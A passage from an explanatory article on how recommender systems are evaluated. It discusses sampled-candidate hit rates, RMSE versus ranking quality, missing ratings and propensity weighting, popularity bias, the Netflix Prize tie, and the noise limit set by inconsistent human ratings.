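With 384,573 cases, the random choice of films hardly affects the results. If the cases were independent, chance would typically move a figure like 4.3% by about 0.03 percentage points. The small number of methods is a greater limitation, because five methods allow only four comparisons between neighbours, all on one data set. The benefit of cutting RMSE by a hundredth of a star varied twentyfold among those comparisons, so nobody could use them to predict what a further 1% reduction would achieve.

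The random films were also easy to beat. Koren acknowledged that most of them would probably not interest the customer. Every film had the same chance of being drawn as a rival, whereas a film appeared as a favourite each time someone in the set had given it five stars. The favourites were therefore mostly well-known films, and a method could do well partly by ranking well-known films above obscure ones. Koren likened the film average to a best-seller list, but a film with a high average rating may have few viewers. A list of the most frequently rated films would have better tested how much popularity alone could achieve, but he didn't include one.

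Customers may also love films they have never rated. If a system filled a customer's top ten with unseen films the customer would adore, pushing *Titanic* down to eleventh place, a test that only recognises rated favourites would count this as a failure. Tian (2020), in *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results*, simulated missing data and found that it can make a recommender based on popularity appear to beat a perfect personalised one. Koren's test did not show this reversal, because his non-personalised baseline came last, but it could still have understated how well a method finds unfamiliar films.

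### How a random sample can reverse the order

Many researchers adopted tests like Koren's, often with far fewer random films. In *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* (2020), Krichene and Rendle of Google Research showed that such a test can rank systems in the wrong order. In one example, two systems each sort 10,000 items for five users, and each user has one relevant item. One system always puts that item in 100th place, while the other puts one user's item second and the other four much lower.

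| System | Places of the five relevant items | In the top ten of all 10,000 | In the top ten against 99 random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0% | 100% |
| Hit-or-miss | 2, 212, 743, 1,548, 5,342 | 20% | 57% |

Only the hit-or-miss system puts relevant items in a user's top ten, yet the steady one scores far higher on the sampled test. An item in 100th place has about 1% of the catalogue ahead of it. A random sample of 99 other items will include about one of those, so the item comes second or so and easily makes the top ten. Even the item in 743rd place makes it about four times out of five. The top ten of 100 is a tenth of the sample, so the test roughly measures whether an item is among the top 1,000 in the catalogue.

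Repeating the draw doesn't help, because the average still puts the systems in the wrong order. In this example, the hit rates gave the right order only once the test used about 5,000 random items, half the catalogue. The smaller the sample, the more every ranking measure behaves like AUC, the chance that a relevant item ranks above a random irrelevant one. AUC gives as much credit for moving an item from 101st place to 100th as for moving it from second to first, so it is of little use for judging a top-ten list.

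The reversal also occurred with real systems. Krichene and Rendle took 6,040 users of the film-rating site MovieLens, hid the film each had rated most recently and tested three systems on finding it. When the systems ranked the whole catalogue, the one with the highest top-ten hit rate also put the hidden film near the very bottom for over 1,600 users. When the systems ranked the hidden film against only 100 random films, the order of the three hit rates reversed.

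Koren's design was less vulnerable, because he used 1,000 random films and the hit rates above count only the first place or the first three. Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, give a formula that shows how much less. If a film is in place $R$ in a catalogue of $N$ films, the chance that it beats all of $S$ random rivals is

$$\binom{N-R}{S} \Big/ \binom{N-1}{S}$$

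When Koren's test draws 1,000 rivals from the catalogue of 17,770 films, the film ranked tenth in the whole catalogue comes first in 59% of draws, and the film ranked fiftieth in 6%. Coming first in the test is therefore roughly equivalent to being in the top 18 of the catalogue, though the cutoff is not sharp. Being in the best 0.2% is roughly equivalent to being in the top 53.

The integrated model might still be no better than SVD at filling a real top ten. That would require most of its extra favourites to rank just outside the top ten, where they could come first in many of the draws without reaching a customer's list. This seems unlikely given the size of the gap, but Koren's figures don't rule it out.

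Krichene and Rendle also offer corrections for researchers who have to sample. The simplest scales up a film's place in the sample to estimate its place in the catalogue. If $m$ random rivals come from a catalogue of $n$ films and the favourite is in place $\tilde{r}$ among them, the estimate is

$$1 + \frac{(n-1)(\tilde{r}-1)}{m}$$

In Koren's test, a favourite with one random film ahead of it would rank an estimated 19th or so, so only favourites that beat all 1,000 films would count as reaching the top ten. His first-place figures are therefore already the corrected hit rates. More elaborate corrections did better on MovieLens. The uncorrected measures needed over 1,000 random films, about a third of the catalogue, to put two of the systems in the right order, whereas one correction needed fewer than 60. Corrections also add random variation, so a study that uses them has to repeat the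 draw and may miss small differences.

### Whether the full catalogue is the right standard

Krichene and Rendle advised researchers to avoid sampling if they can. Hidasi and Czapp agreed, calling it a common and severe flaw and pointing out that real recommenders rank all their items. Ranking every item can take a lot of computation. One of Hidasi and Czapp's tests requires 887,369 lists of 172,756 items each, or about 153 billion scores. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) defends sampling because commercial catalogues can contain tens of millions of items, and calls for better corrections.

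Testing on the full catalogue may not give the right answer either. *On Target Item Sampling in Offline Recommender System Evaluation* (Cañamares and Castells, 2020) compared results from candidate sets of different sizes with an evaluation free of the usual bias in the data. The smallest sets seriously distorted comparisons between systems, but the best size could lie somewhere between the smallest and the largest.

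The imaginary system that ranked ten unseen favourites above *Titanic* shows how testing on a sample could help. In a test over the whole catalogue, *Titanic* always misses the top ten. If the test instead draws 1,000 of the 17,770 films as rivals, there is a 56% chance that none of the ten favourites is drawn, so *Titanic* comes first and the system gets credit. The sample therefore partly makes up for the missing ratings. Whether this benefit outweighs the distortion depends on the data. Comparing sampled and full results cannot show whether it does, because both use the same incomplete ratings.

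Researchers have therefore looked for data with far fewer gaps. In *On the Reliability of Sampling Strategies in Offline Recommender Evaluation*, Pereira, Said and Santos (2025) started with a fully observed data set and simulated different ways in which users might have seen only some of the items. They then checked how well sampled tests recovered the true order of the systems, and found that sampling can distort the results, depending on how the data were produced.

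*On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) used people's own judgments as the standard. In an earlier project, 51 active MovieLens users had marked how interested they were in watching each of the films suggested by several recommenders. Parajuli and colleagues ranked 97 versions of 45 recommenders by how well their top tens matched those judgments, then ranked the same versions in ordinary tests on stored ratings, with three kinds of candidate set. Their scoring gave more credit for relevant films placed higher in the list.

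For top-ten lists, the choice of candidate set made little difference. Testing on all the films put about 61% of pairs of recommenders in the same order as the users' judgments did, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 62% with 1,000 random films, as in Koren's design, and 64% with 1,000 films drawn in proportion to their popularity, but these differences are well within the margin of error. When the users' judgments covered the top 100, the best test on all the films matched the users' order for about 72% of pairs, compared with 68% for the same test on random films and 59% on popularity-weighted films.

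The two versions that did best by the users' judgments were both forms of SVD trained on star ratings. Neither placed higher than 22nd in any test on stored ratings.

The second data set came from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, where 1,411 users had been shown nearly all of 3,327 short videos. Tests on the ordinary, incomplete data put between 58% and 80% of pairs of recommenders in the wrong order, whichever candidate set the researchers chose. Parajuli and colleagues suggest that treating viewing time as a rating may be one cause, but they did not isolate the causes.

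Tests with sampled rivals are still used. *REPREC* (2026) ranks each hidden item against 200 others, some chosen at random and some for their popularity, because popular items are more plausible rivals. *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (2026) takes its rivals from the items that another recommender had already ranked highly for the user, because random rivals can make the task artificially easy.

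The MovieLens results suggest that Koren's use of 1,000 random films is a smaller problem for his experiment than his reliance on stored ratings. Ranking all 17,770 films would have given him a better estimate of which films reach the top ten, but it could still only have identified favourites among films that customers had already chosen to rate.

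## Can a system with a larger RMSE make better recommendations?

A system with a larger RMSE can make better recommendations. In 2010, Koren, Cremonesi and Turrin put more methods through a test like Koren's earlier one, and the best lists came from methods whose scores were not predicted ratings. Measured against real star ratings, those scores would have had a very large RMSE. The mismatch arises mainly because RMSE covers only films that people chose to rate, while a recommender picks from the films they haven't rated.

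### Good lists without predicted ratings

Naranjo, in *Recommender Algorithms*, a student's account of the 2010 experiment, describes the design. The researchers used the Netflix data and a million ratings that 6,040 MovieLens users had given to 3,883 films. As in Koren's earlier test, they ranked each hidden five-star favourite against 1,000 random films, but this time they drew only films that the user had not rated. These are four of the methods:

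| Method | What it sorts films by | RMSE (Netflix data) | Favourites in the top ten (MovieLens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric SVD | Predicted stars | 0.9000 | 28% |
| Most popular | Number of ratings, the same for every user | none | 29% |
| Summed neighbourhood | Total evidence from similar films | none | 44% |
| PureSVD | A score from a table with zeros for missing ratings | none | 52% |

Asymmetric SVD, one of Koren's own models, has an RMSE about 5% lower than Cinematch's. On MovieLens, it found no more favourites than a list of the most frequently rated films, which ignores individual taste, while two simple methods found far more.

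The summed neighbourhood changes one step of the correlation neighbourhood, the popular method that had done so badly in Koren's earlier test. To predict how user $u$ would rate film $i$, the older method starts from a baseline $b_{ui}$, which allows for how generous the user is and how well people like the film. It then adds a weighted average:

$$\hat{r}_{ui} = b_{ui} + \frac{\sum_j s_{ij}\,(r_{uj} - b_{uj})}{\sum_j s_{ij}}$$

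The sums run over films $j$ that resemble film $i$ and that the user has rated, and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of the two films. The newer method leaves out the denominator, so it adds up the evidence instead of averaging it.

Suppose two films both have a baseline of 3.5 stars. The user has rated one film similar to *Alpha* and twenty films similar to *Beta*, each one star above its own baseline, and all the similarities are 0.5. The average predicts 4.5 stars for both films. The sum gives *Alpha* a score of 4 and *Beta* a score of 13.5. The sum is useless as a prediction because 13.5 is outside the rating scale, but it sensibly ranks *Beta* higher because twenty ratings support it and only one supports *Alpha*.

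PureSVD begins by writing a zero wherever a rating is missing. It then condenses the whole table into a short row of numbers for each film and scores film $i$ for user $u$ as

$$\text{score}_{ui} = \mathbf{r}_u\, Q\, \mathbf{q}_i^{\top}$$

where $\mathbf{r}_u$ is the user's row of ratings, zeros included, $Q$ contains the numbers for all the films, and $\mathbf{q}_i$ contains those for film $i$. More than 95% of the MovieLens table consists of zeros, so most scores are close to zero. A score of 1.2 doesn't mean that the user would give the film 1.2 stars. It means that people with similar rating histories rated this film more often, or more highly, than a film with a score of 0.3. That is enough for sorting.

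RMSE isn't a fair measure of methods like these. *Offline Evaluation Options for Recommender Systems*, by Cañamares, Castells and Moffat, points out that RMSE only makes sense for scores on the same scale as the ratings. For example, it can be calculated for a list of films sorted by average rating, but not for one sorted by popularity.

RMSE was a better guide to recommendation quality in the Netflix results. Naranjo reports that the popularity list beat the correlation neighbourhood, whose RMSE was 0.9406, but lost to asymmetric SVD and to SVD++, another of Koren's models, whose RMSE was 0.8911. Among the methods that predict stars, the more accurate ones found more favourites, but PureSVD beat them all.

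Ranking by popularity did well partly because each favourite was compared with randomly chosen films. The researchers counted the top 1.7% of the Netflix catalogue, about 300 films, as the most popular. A draw of 1,000 random films would include only about 17 of those, so a popularity ranking puts any favourite from that group in about the top 18 without using any information about the user.

The researchers therefore repeated the test without the most popular films. The popularity list's hit rate on MovieLens inevitably dropped sharply, while PureSVD still put about 40% of the remaining favourites in the top ten and again came first. On the Netflix data, the correlation neighbourhood did better than before, although several methods still beat it. *Performance of Recommender Algorithms on Top-n Recommendation Tasks* concluded that improvements in RMSE "often do not translate into accuracy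 improvements", and warned researchers to choose test films carefully because a few very popular ones can distort the result.

In his doctoral thesis on recommenders at the telecoms company Orange, *Recommender systems in industrial contexts*, Meyer (2012) reached a similar conclusion. He separated four tasks: predicting a rating, ranking a list, finding unknown items the user will appreciate, and finding items similar to a given one. He also separated heavy users from light ones and popular items from unpopular ones. Across these tests, he found "no clear correlation" between RMSE and other measures of quality. The two serious methods he compared, a neighbourhood method and a relative of SVD, had different strengths for different groups of users and items, which a single average would hide.

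Meyer tested only four methods, though, and two of them were baselines (a random predictor and one based on average ratings). Four methods are enough to show that squared error and ranking quality sometimes order methods differently, but too few to give a reliable correlation. His result therefore hardly counts against the studies that found the two measures to be strongly correlated.

### The ratings that people never gave

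A researcher can calculate a prediction's error only if the user has rated the film. This matters because the rated films are not a fair sample of the catalogue. Ratings are missing not at random, since people tend to watch and rate films they expect to like and never get round to most of the films they would hate.

Showing this requires ratings of items that people did not choose to rate, and Yahoo!'s music service collected some. Benjamin Marlin and Richard Zemel analysed the data in 2009. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) describes two sets of ratings. One contains over 300,000 ratings that 15,400 users gave to songs they chose. For the other, 5,400 of those users each rated ten songs picked at random.

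For a simulation described below, Schnabel and colleagues needed a realistic distribution for a complete set of ratings, including those that people would normally leave out, and they took one from Marlin and Zemel. The errors they report imply that about 53% of its ratings are one star, 24% two, 14% three, 6% four and less than 3% five, with an average of about 1.8. In the MovieLens data, where people chose what to rate, only 6% of the ratings are one star and 21% are five, with an average of about 3.5. Some of this difference may exist because Marlin and Zemel's ratings are of songs and MovieLens's are of films, but that is unlikely to explain all of it.

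A system that learns from ratings users chose to give is trained mostly on films that people expected to enjoy. To make a list, however, it has to score thousands of films that the user has ignored, often for good reason. If it overrates even a few dozen of them, they can fill the top ten while barely raising the RMSE.

### Counting an absent rating as weak evidence of dislike

Harald Steck of Bell Labs proposed a remedy in 2010: let the absence of a rating count slightly against a film. Steck and Xin (2010), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Framework and its Variants for Training Top-k Recommender Systems*, derive it as follows. Before looking at the data, assume that every user would give every film the same low rating, $r_0$, but hold that belief only weakly. Then let the actual ratings correct it. Apart from some details of the penalty, training means choosing the predictions $\hat{r}_{ui}$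 that minimise

$$\sum_{\text{rated}} \left(r_{ui} - \hat{r}_{ui}\right)^2 \;+\; w \sum_{\text{all}} \left(r_0 - \hat{r}_{ui}\right)^2 \;+\; \text{penalty}$$

The first sum is the usual squared error on the films that people rated. The second covers every combination of a user and a film, rated or not, and pulls each prediction towards $r_0$ with a strength set by the weight $w$. The penalty reduces overfitting to quirks of the data. With $w = 0$, this is ordinary training for a low RMSE.

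Steck and Xin set $r_0$ to two stars and tried weights of 0.005, 0.0005 and 0.00005. Even the largest hardly affects a film that the user has rated. If the user gave it five stars, the target for the prediction becomes

$$\frac{5 + 0.005 \times 2}{1.005} \approx 4.99$$

The model treats each unrated film as if the user had given it two stars, but this imaginary rating has only 0.005 times the weight of a real one. Netflix customers left about 84 films unrated for each one they rated, so the imaginary ratings together count for about 42% as much as the real ones. A film can still get a high score if similar users liked it, but an obscure film needs some evidence in its favor to make the list.

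Steck and Xin tried this on the Netflix data with the same kind of test. Their ordinary model, with $w = 0$, had an RMSE of 0.922, better than Cinematch's. Yet its hit rate was low compared with those of a list of the most frequently rated films and an SVD that filled the blanks with zeros. Adding a small positive weight improved the hit rate considerably, and Steck had found the same in a test earlier that year.

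The ordinary model performed worse than a popularity list on the Netflix data, whereas asymmetric SVD and SVD++ had performed better than one. Unlike the ordinary model, those two also learn from which films customers have rated, regardless of how many stars they gave. This fits the suspicion that some of the success of Koren's integrated model in 2008 came from the same information.

This doesn't mean that squared error itself is the problem. PureSVD fills the blanks in the table with zeros and then minimises squared error. *Top-N recommendations from expressive recommender systems* (Stark, 2015) does the same with a different kind of model, which describes each user's taste as a probability distribution, and its recommendations were about as accurate as PureSVD's. These methods and Steck's minimise an average squared error, as the Netflix contestants did, but they average over the whole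 table instead of the 1% of it that people filled in.

The idea also works when nobody gives ratings. Steck and Xin used six months of television viewing records from 14,731 people in Britain and treated an unwatched programme as weak evidence of dislike. In preliminary tests, the top 1% of their model's ranking included 67% of the programmes that a viewer went on to watch nearly to the end. The figure was 55% for a neighbourhood model and 62% for an earlier method that Koren had helped to design, which also counts not watching a programme as evidence of dislike.

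The remedy is crude, however, because every blank gets the same two stars, whether the user has avoided the film for years or never heard of it. The model therefore also treats films the user would love but hasn't seen as probable failures. Someone also has to choose the weight. Steck and Xin suggest the value that gives the best hit rate on test data, but this passes any bias in the hit rate on to the recommender.

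### Making rare ratings count for more

Schnabel and colleagues addressed the problem by correcting the error measure. They compare recommending a film with giving a patient a drug. Doctors' records show how patients fared on the drugs they took, but a statistician has to account for doctors not prescribing those drugs at random.

In their opening example, some users love horror films and hate romances, and others feel the opposite. Everyone mostly rates films in the genre they love. A system can therefore predict ratings for the other genre very badly with little effect on its measured error, and can end up with a lower average error, as usually calculated, than a much better system.

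To test this numerically, they took 100,000 MovieLens ratings by 944 users, used a model to fill in the missing ratings for all 1,683 films, and adjusted the results to match Marlin and Zemel's distribution. This gave them a complete, partly artificial table in which they knew every "true" rating. They then hid 95% of the table, hiding low ratings more often than high ones. A rating of four or five stars was 64 times as likely to remain visible as a rating of one star.

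Two of the artificial predictors they compared are nearly perfect. Each gets every rating right except for a set of films that it wrongly predicts as five stars, as many as there are true five-star films. For one predictor, those films deserve one star. For the other, they deserve four. Half of each predictor's apparent favourites are therefore wrong, but a user would much prefer the one that mistakes good films for great ones. Here is the calculation for 100,000 combinations of user and film, of which 5,000 have a surviving rating. The chances of survival follow from the errors that Schnabel and colleagues report:

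| | Mistakes one-star films for five | Mistakes four-star films for five |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 2,550 | 2,550 |
| Size of each error (stars) | 4 | 1 |
| True average error | 0.102 | 0.026 |
| Chance that a misjudged film's rating survives | 0.53% | 34% |
| Wrong predictions that a researcher can see | about 14 | about 867 |
| Average error on surviving ratings | 0.011 | 0.173 |
| Weight given to each of those ratings | 188 | 2.9 |
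| Weighted average error | 0.102 | 0.026 |

Measured by mean absolute error on the surviving ratings, the worse predictor appears about sixteen times as accurate as the better one, because nearly all its blunders are on films whose ratings are missing. The order is also wrong under RMSE, which is 0.21 for the worse predictor and 0.42 for the better one on the surviving ratings, but 0.64 and 0.16 over the whole table.

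The last two rows show the correction, called inverse-propensity weighting. A rating's propensity, $p_{ui}$, is its chance of being recorded. Each recorded error counts $1/p_{ui}$ times, and the total is divided by the number $n$ of all combinations of users and films:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{\text{recorded}} \frac{\left|\hat{r}_{ui} - r_{ui}\right|}{p_{ui}}$$

A rating with a 1 in 188 chance of appearing in the data is counted 188 times when it does appear, to make up for similar ratings that are missing. Each rating in the full table therefore counts once on average, so on average the weighted error equals the error over the full table. The same weights work for squared error and for measures of list quality.

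A third predictor in the same test shows that missing ratings are not the whole explanation. It predicts three stars for every film that deserves three or less, and four stars for everything better, so it always ranks good films above bad ones. Over the complete table, with no ratings missing, its average error is 1.32 stars, thirteen times that of the predictor that mistakes one-star films for five-star ones. Yet its top 50 scored 46.5 on discounted cumulated gain, the measure of list quality that Cossock and Zhang used, against 30.8 for the other predictor. Linden had argued in his essay that a system with a larger error could make better lists.

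Schnabel and colleagues also used the weights for training. On the Yahoo! songs, they trained an SVD-like model with and without the weights on the ratings people had chosen to give, and tested both versions on the randomly picked songs. The average squared error was 1.89 without the weights and 0.99 with them. They repeated this with 290 online workers who shopped for a coat in a simulated store, then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. There the error fell less, from 1.20 to 1.09.

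Predictions for the songs became much more accurate, but the lists may not have changed much. If the test songs had the distribution given above, predicting 1.8 stars for every user and song would give an average squared error of about 1.1. Most of the gain could therefore come from lowering all the predictions equally, which leaves every user's list in the same order. Schnabel and colleagues reported only prediction errors for these two data sets, so the effect on the ranking is unknown.

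### Where the chances come from

The weights are only as good as the propensities, and a service whose users choose what to rate doesn't know them. For the songs, Schnabel and colleagues estimated them with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{recorded} \mid r) = \frac{P(r \mid \text{recorded}) \times P(\text{recorded})}{P(r)}$$

In their simulation, about 17% of the recorded ratings are five stars, 5% of all combinations have a recorded rating, and about 2.6% of all combinations deserve five stars. The chance that a five-star rating is recorded is then 0.17 × 0.05 / 0.026, or about 33%. Anyone with ordinary data can calculate the two quantities in the numerator. Estimating the denominator, which is how common each rating would be if people rated everything, requires a sample of ratings for random items. Schnabel and colleagues set aside 5% of the randomly picked songs for this, but few services have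 asked their users to rate random items.

For the coats, they estimated the chance that a shopper would rate a coat without using a random sample. They relied on facts such as the shopper's age and gender, the type of coat and whether the store had promoted it. This works only if such facts account for the link between liking a coat and rating it. If shoppers also look at coats because a friend recommended them, the weights will be wrong. If a rating's estimated chance is twice the true one, the rating gets half the weight it should.

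In the simulation, poor estimates of the propensities never made the weighted measure worse than the ordinary one. But the simulation was a favourable case, because the chance of recording a rating depended only on the number of stars, as the formula assumes. Real people are more likely to rate films that are famous, recent or on the home page.

Large weights also make the results unstable. In the table above, all of the worse predictor's estimated error comes from about 14 ratings, each counted 188 times. The actual test had about 16 times as many combinations, and the estimate still typically varied by about 7% from one random sample to the next. That variation is small enough to distinguish 0.102 from 0.026, but too large to detect a 1% improvement. If users never rate some films, weighting can't correct for the missing ratings.

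### Popularity bias in hit rates

A hit rate counts only films that users are known to like. According to Steck and Xin, missing ratings don't bias it if a user is equally likely to rate each of the films they love. The rated favourites are then a fair sample of all the user's favourites, and the share of the sample that reaches the top ten is a fair estimate of the share of all favourites that does, however many bad films go unrated. This assumption is much weaker than the one behind RMSE, but it is probably false, since people can't rate a film they have never heard of.

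Cañamares and colleagues explain how this favours popular films. Researchers usually split the ratings at random into training and test sets, so films with many ratings in one also have many in the other. Most tests count a recommended film without a test rating as a miss, so a system that recommends popular films is likely to have fewer misses. This advantage comes from how the data were collected, and it exists even if the user would have preferred an obscure film.

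Removing the most popular films, as Cremonesi, Koren and Turrin did, deals with this abruptly. Steck and Xin tried a gradual correction. Suppose that the chance of a favourite being rated grows with the film's true popularity, the number of people who love it, raised to some power $\gamma$. The number of five-star ratings that researchers can see, $N_{\text{obs}}$, is the true number multiplied by that chance, so it grows with the power $\gamma + 1$. To undo the bias, each hit should count in proportion to

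$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{obs}}^{\,\gamma/(\gamma+1)}}$$

With $\gamma = 0$, every hit counts equally, as in the ordinary hit rate. With $\gamma = 1$, the weight is one over the square root of $N_{\text{obs}}$, so finding a favourite with 100 five-star ratings counts ten times as much as finding one with 10,000.

Steck and Xin compared their models under several values of $\gamma$ and with the most popular tenth of films removed. A small positive weight for absent ratings gave the best hit rate every time, though its advantage shrank as the correction grew stronger. The popularity list and the SVD with zeros for blanks did surprisingly well when every hit counted equally, but rather poorly under the strongest corrections. That SVD is close to PureSVD, so some of PureSVD's success in 2010 may have come from recommending popular films, although it also won the 2010 tests that left out the most popular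 ones.

Nobody can determine the right value of $\gamma$ from the data, because that would require knowing the ratings that people never gave. The strongest correction also gives a film with a single five-star rating as much weight as one with thousands, so a few stray or fraudulent ratings could decide which system scores best.

Other choices in the test can matter as much. Cañamares and colleagues show that changing how researchers divide the data, which items the systems have to rank, or what happens when a system can't score an item can reverse the result of a comparison. They also mention that Steck found a case in 2013 where the better of two algorithms depended on whether the candidate set included all the unrated items or none of them.

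Ranking a rated favourite against films that the user has not rated has a more basic weakness. A system that could predict exactly which films a person will rate, but not whether the person will like them, would always put the rated film ahead of all 1,000 unrated ones and achieve a perfect hit rate. RMSE has the opposite weakness, since it tests only how well a system predicts people's ratings of films they chose to rate. Methods that fill the blanks with zeros or low ratings learn to predict both what people will rate and what they will like, which gives them an advantage in the hit-rate test that may not make their lists any better.

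This complicates the case against RMSE, and so does the MovieLens comparison by Parajuli and colleagues. The systems that users judged best in that comparison were trained on star ratings, but they placed much lower in tests on stored ratings. The comparison had only 51 users, so it is weak evidence that models trained on stars are better. But it does suggest that a system can have a lower hit rate than others, as Koren's asymmetric SVD did, and still recommend films that people want to watch.

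## Is a gap of one percent larger than the noise in the ratings?

On the Netflix Prize's test set, a 1% gap in RMSE was about seventeen times the uncertainty from testing on a limited sample of ratings, so luck in the choice of ratings cannot explain it. But ratings are also noisy because people are inconsistent. Someone who gives a film four stars today might give it three next month. This inconsistency limits how accurate any system can be, and nobody knows how close the best Netflix entries came to that limit.

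### Luck in the choice of test ratings

Another 1.4 million ratings from the same customers would have given every team a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of such chance variation. If prediction errors follow a bell curve, the standard error of an RMSE measured on $n$ ratings is

$$\frac{\text{RMSE}}{\sqrt{2n}} = \frac{0.8567}{\sqrt{2 \times 1{,}408{,}789}} \approx 0.0005$$

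The winning entry's RMSE on the test set was 0.8567. One percent of that is about 0.0086, or seventeen times the standard error calculated from this RMSE and the number of ratings in the set. Real errors don't quite fit the standard error formula, because very large misses may be more common than on a bell curve and one customer's errors may be related. But even if the true standard error were twice as large, a 1% gap would be more than eight standard errors.

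Comparing two systems on the same ratings is even more precise. Cinematch's RMSE was 0.0011 higher on the test set than on the quiz set, and the winning entry's was 0.0013 higher. The test ratings were evidently a little harder for both systems to predict, so most of the increase cancels when you subtract one system's score from the other's.

To see how much uncertainty remains, take the difference between two systems' squared errors on a single rating:

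$$e_A^2 - e_B^2 = (e_A - e_B)(e_A + e_B)$$

The first factor is the difference between the two predictions, which is typically $D$ stars. The second is typically about twice the RMSE if the systems make similar errors. Converting the average squared error back into an RMSE divides by twice the RMSE, which leaves

$$\text{standard error of the gap} \approx \frac{D}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This assumes that the systems don't disagree more on films where their errors are large. For the invented systems A and B, whose predictions differed by 0.18 stars, the standard error of the gap would be 0.00015 on Netflix's test set. It would be about 0.0008 if each system were tested on its own set of 1.4 million ratings. Detecting their 1% gap at two standard errors would take about 1,600 shared ratings, or two separate sets of 40,000 each.

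### The tie

The final gap between the top two teams was too small to measure reliably even with this test set. Koren's team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, and an alliance of teams called The Ensemble both had an RMSE of 0.8567. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* gives two more digits: 0.856704 for Koren's team and 0.856714 for The Ensemble. But the rules counted only four decimal places, as Töscher, Jahrer and Bell (2009) explain in *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*. Ties went to the earlier submission, so Koren's team won because it had submitted its entry 20 minutes before The Ensemble.

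The two entries were not copies of each other. An equal blend of their predictions had an RMSE of 0.8555, which makes it possible to work out how far apart the predictions were:

$$D^2 = 4\,(0.8567^2 - 0.8555^2) \approx 0.0082$$

The two entries' predictions typically differed by about 0.09 stars, and the standard error of the gap was about 0.00008, eight times the gap. The Ensemble could easily have come out ahead on another sample of ratings, and it did on the quiz set, with an RMSE of 0.8553 against 0.8554. A fellow contestant suggested in *Thanks and Congratulations* (2009) that The Ensemble had tuned its entry slightly too closely to the quiz scores. That may be right, but chance alone could also produce a reversal this small.

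### People who disagree with their own ratings

The standard error does not measure whether a customer would give the same rating again. Researchers test this by asking people to rate the same items more than once. In *The Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, Bellogín, Said and de Vries trace the concern about inconsistent ratings back to a film recommender that Hill and colleagues ran by email in the 1990s. They also mention later re-rating studies, including one on MovieLens and *I Like It... I Like It Not* by Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009).

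*Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior* (Said and Bellogín, 2018) describes a study on Moviepilot, a commercial film site with a scale from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. In April and May 2011, the study asked users to rate films again, chosen at random from those they had already rated. Users could skip films, and the study only counted people who gave at least 20 new ratings. It collected 6,299 new ratings of 2,329 films from 306 users. A difference between a user's old and new ratings of a film might reflect a real change of taste or a passing mood.

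*Assessment of Prediction Techniques* (Jasberg and Sizov, 2017) reports an experiment in which 67 people rated five film and television trailers five times each, with other trailers mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. Half the participants changed their rating at least once for the trailer with the most consistent ratings, and 90% did so for the least consistent.

Asking people to rate the same thing repeatedly can change their ratings. Jasberg and Sizov also had 110 people rate photographs of European landmarks. The average ratings shifted after the first round, and in the fifth round the ratings became more erratic, which the researchers attributed to fatigue. That leaves about three usable ratings per person and photograph, too few to measure one person's inconsistency well.

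### The lowest error that inconsistent ratings allow

Herlocker and colleagues speculated in their 2004 survey that recommenders might be approaching a "magic barrier", a point where natural variation in people's ratings prevents much further gain in accuracy. Said and Bellogín define it as the RMSE of a perfect system. They split each rating into the average that the person would give the film over many occasions, $\mu$, and a random deviation, $\varepsilon$:

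$$r = \mu + \varepsilon$$

A perfect system predicts $\mu$ and is still wrong by $\varepsilon$, so the barrier is the square root of the average variance of $\varepsilon$. If everyone's ratings vary with the same standard deviation $s$, the barrier is $s$. For example, if people give each film three stars half the time and four stars the other half, the best prediction is 3.5, which is always off by half a star, so the barrier is 0.5.

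An imperfect system has a further error $m$, the typical distance between its predictions and $\mu$. The two parts add up as squares:

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = s^2 + m^2$$

Only $m$ can be reduced by a better system. Nobody measured $s$ for Netflix's customers, but we can calculate what the contest achieved under different assumptions:

| Assumed noise in ratings, $s$ (stars) | Cinematch's avoidable error, $m$ | Winner's avoidable error, $m$ | Reduction in $m$ | Further cut in $m$ needed to take another 1% off the winner's RMSE |
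|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 14% | 1.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 24% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 41% | 8% |
| 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 75% | impossible |

The noisier the ratings are, the less room the winners left for improvement. If the ratings are very noisy, another 1% might be out of reach. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* suggests that a 10% improvement on Cinematch is close to the best possible with these data. Blending the two top entries gave a 10.19% improvement, slightly more than either achieved alone, so neither entry had reached the limit.

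That blend also shows that $s$ was not much above 0.8555, since a system can beat the barrier only by luck, and luck makes little difference over 1.4 million ratings. In *Probabilistic Perspectives on Collecting Human Uncertainty in Predictive Data Mining* (Jasberg and Sizov, 2017), participants marked how appropriate they found each possible rating of a trailer, from one star to five, and the typical spread was 1.3 stars. Netflix customers' actual ratings cannot have varied that much, because then no entry could have had an RMSE much below 1.3. People evidently find a wider range of ratings appropriate than they would actually give.

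Estimates from re-rating also depend on the formula. Suppose people's first and second ratings typically differ by one star. If both ratings are equally noisy and the noise is independent, $s$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71 stars. Said and Bellogín measure each rating's distance from the midpoint of the two, which gives 0.5. Bellogín and colleagues use the whole difference, which gives 1, so their formula puts the barrier twice as high as Said and Bellogín's, although both papers use the Moviepilot ratings.

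The barrier probably differs between users too. Bellogín and colleagues sorted MovieLens users by how much their ratings varied within each genre. The same recommender had an RMSE of 0.97 for the half whose ratings varied less and 1.20 for the other half. But this variation is an imperfect measure of inconsistency, because someone who loves some comedies and hates others may have stable opinions and still be harder to predict than someone who gives almost every comedy three stars.

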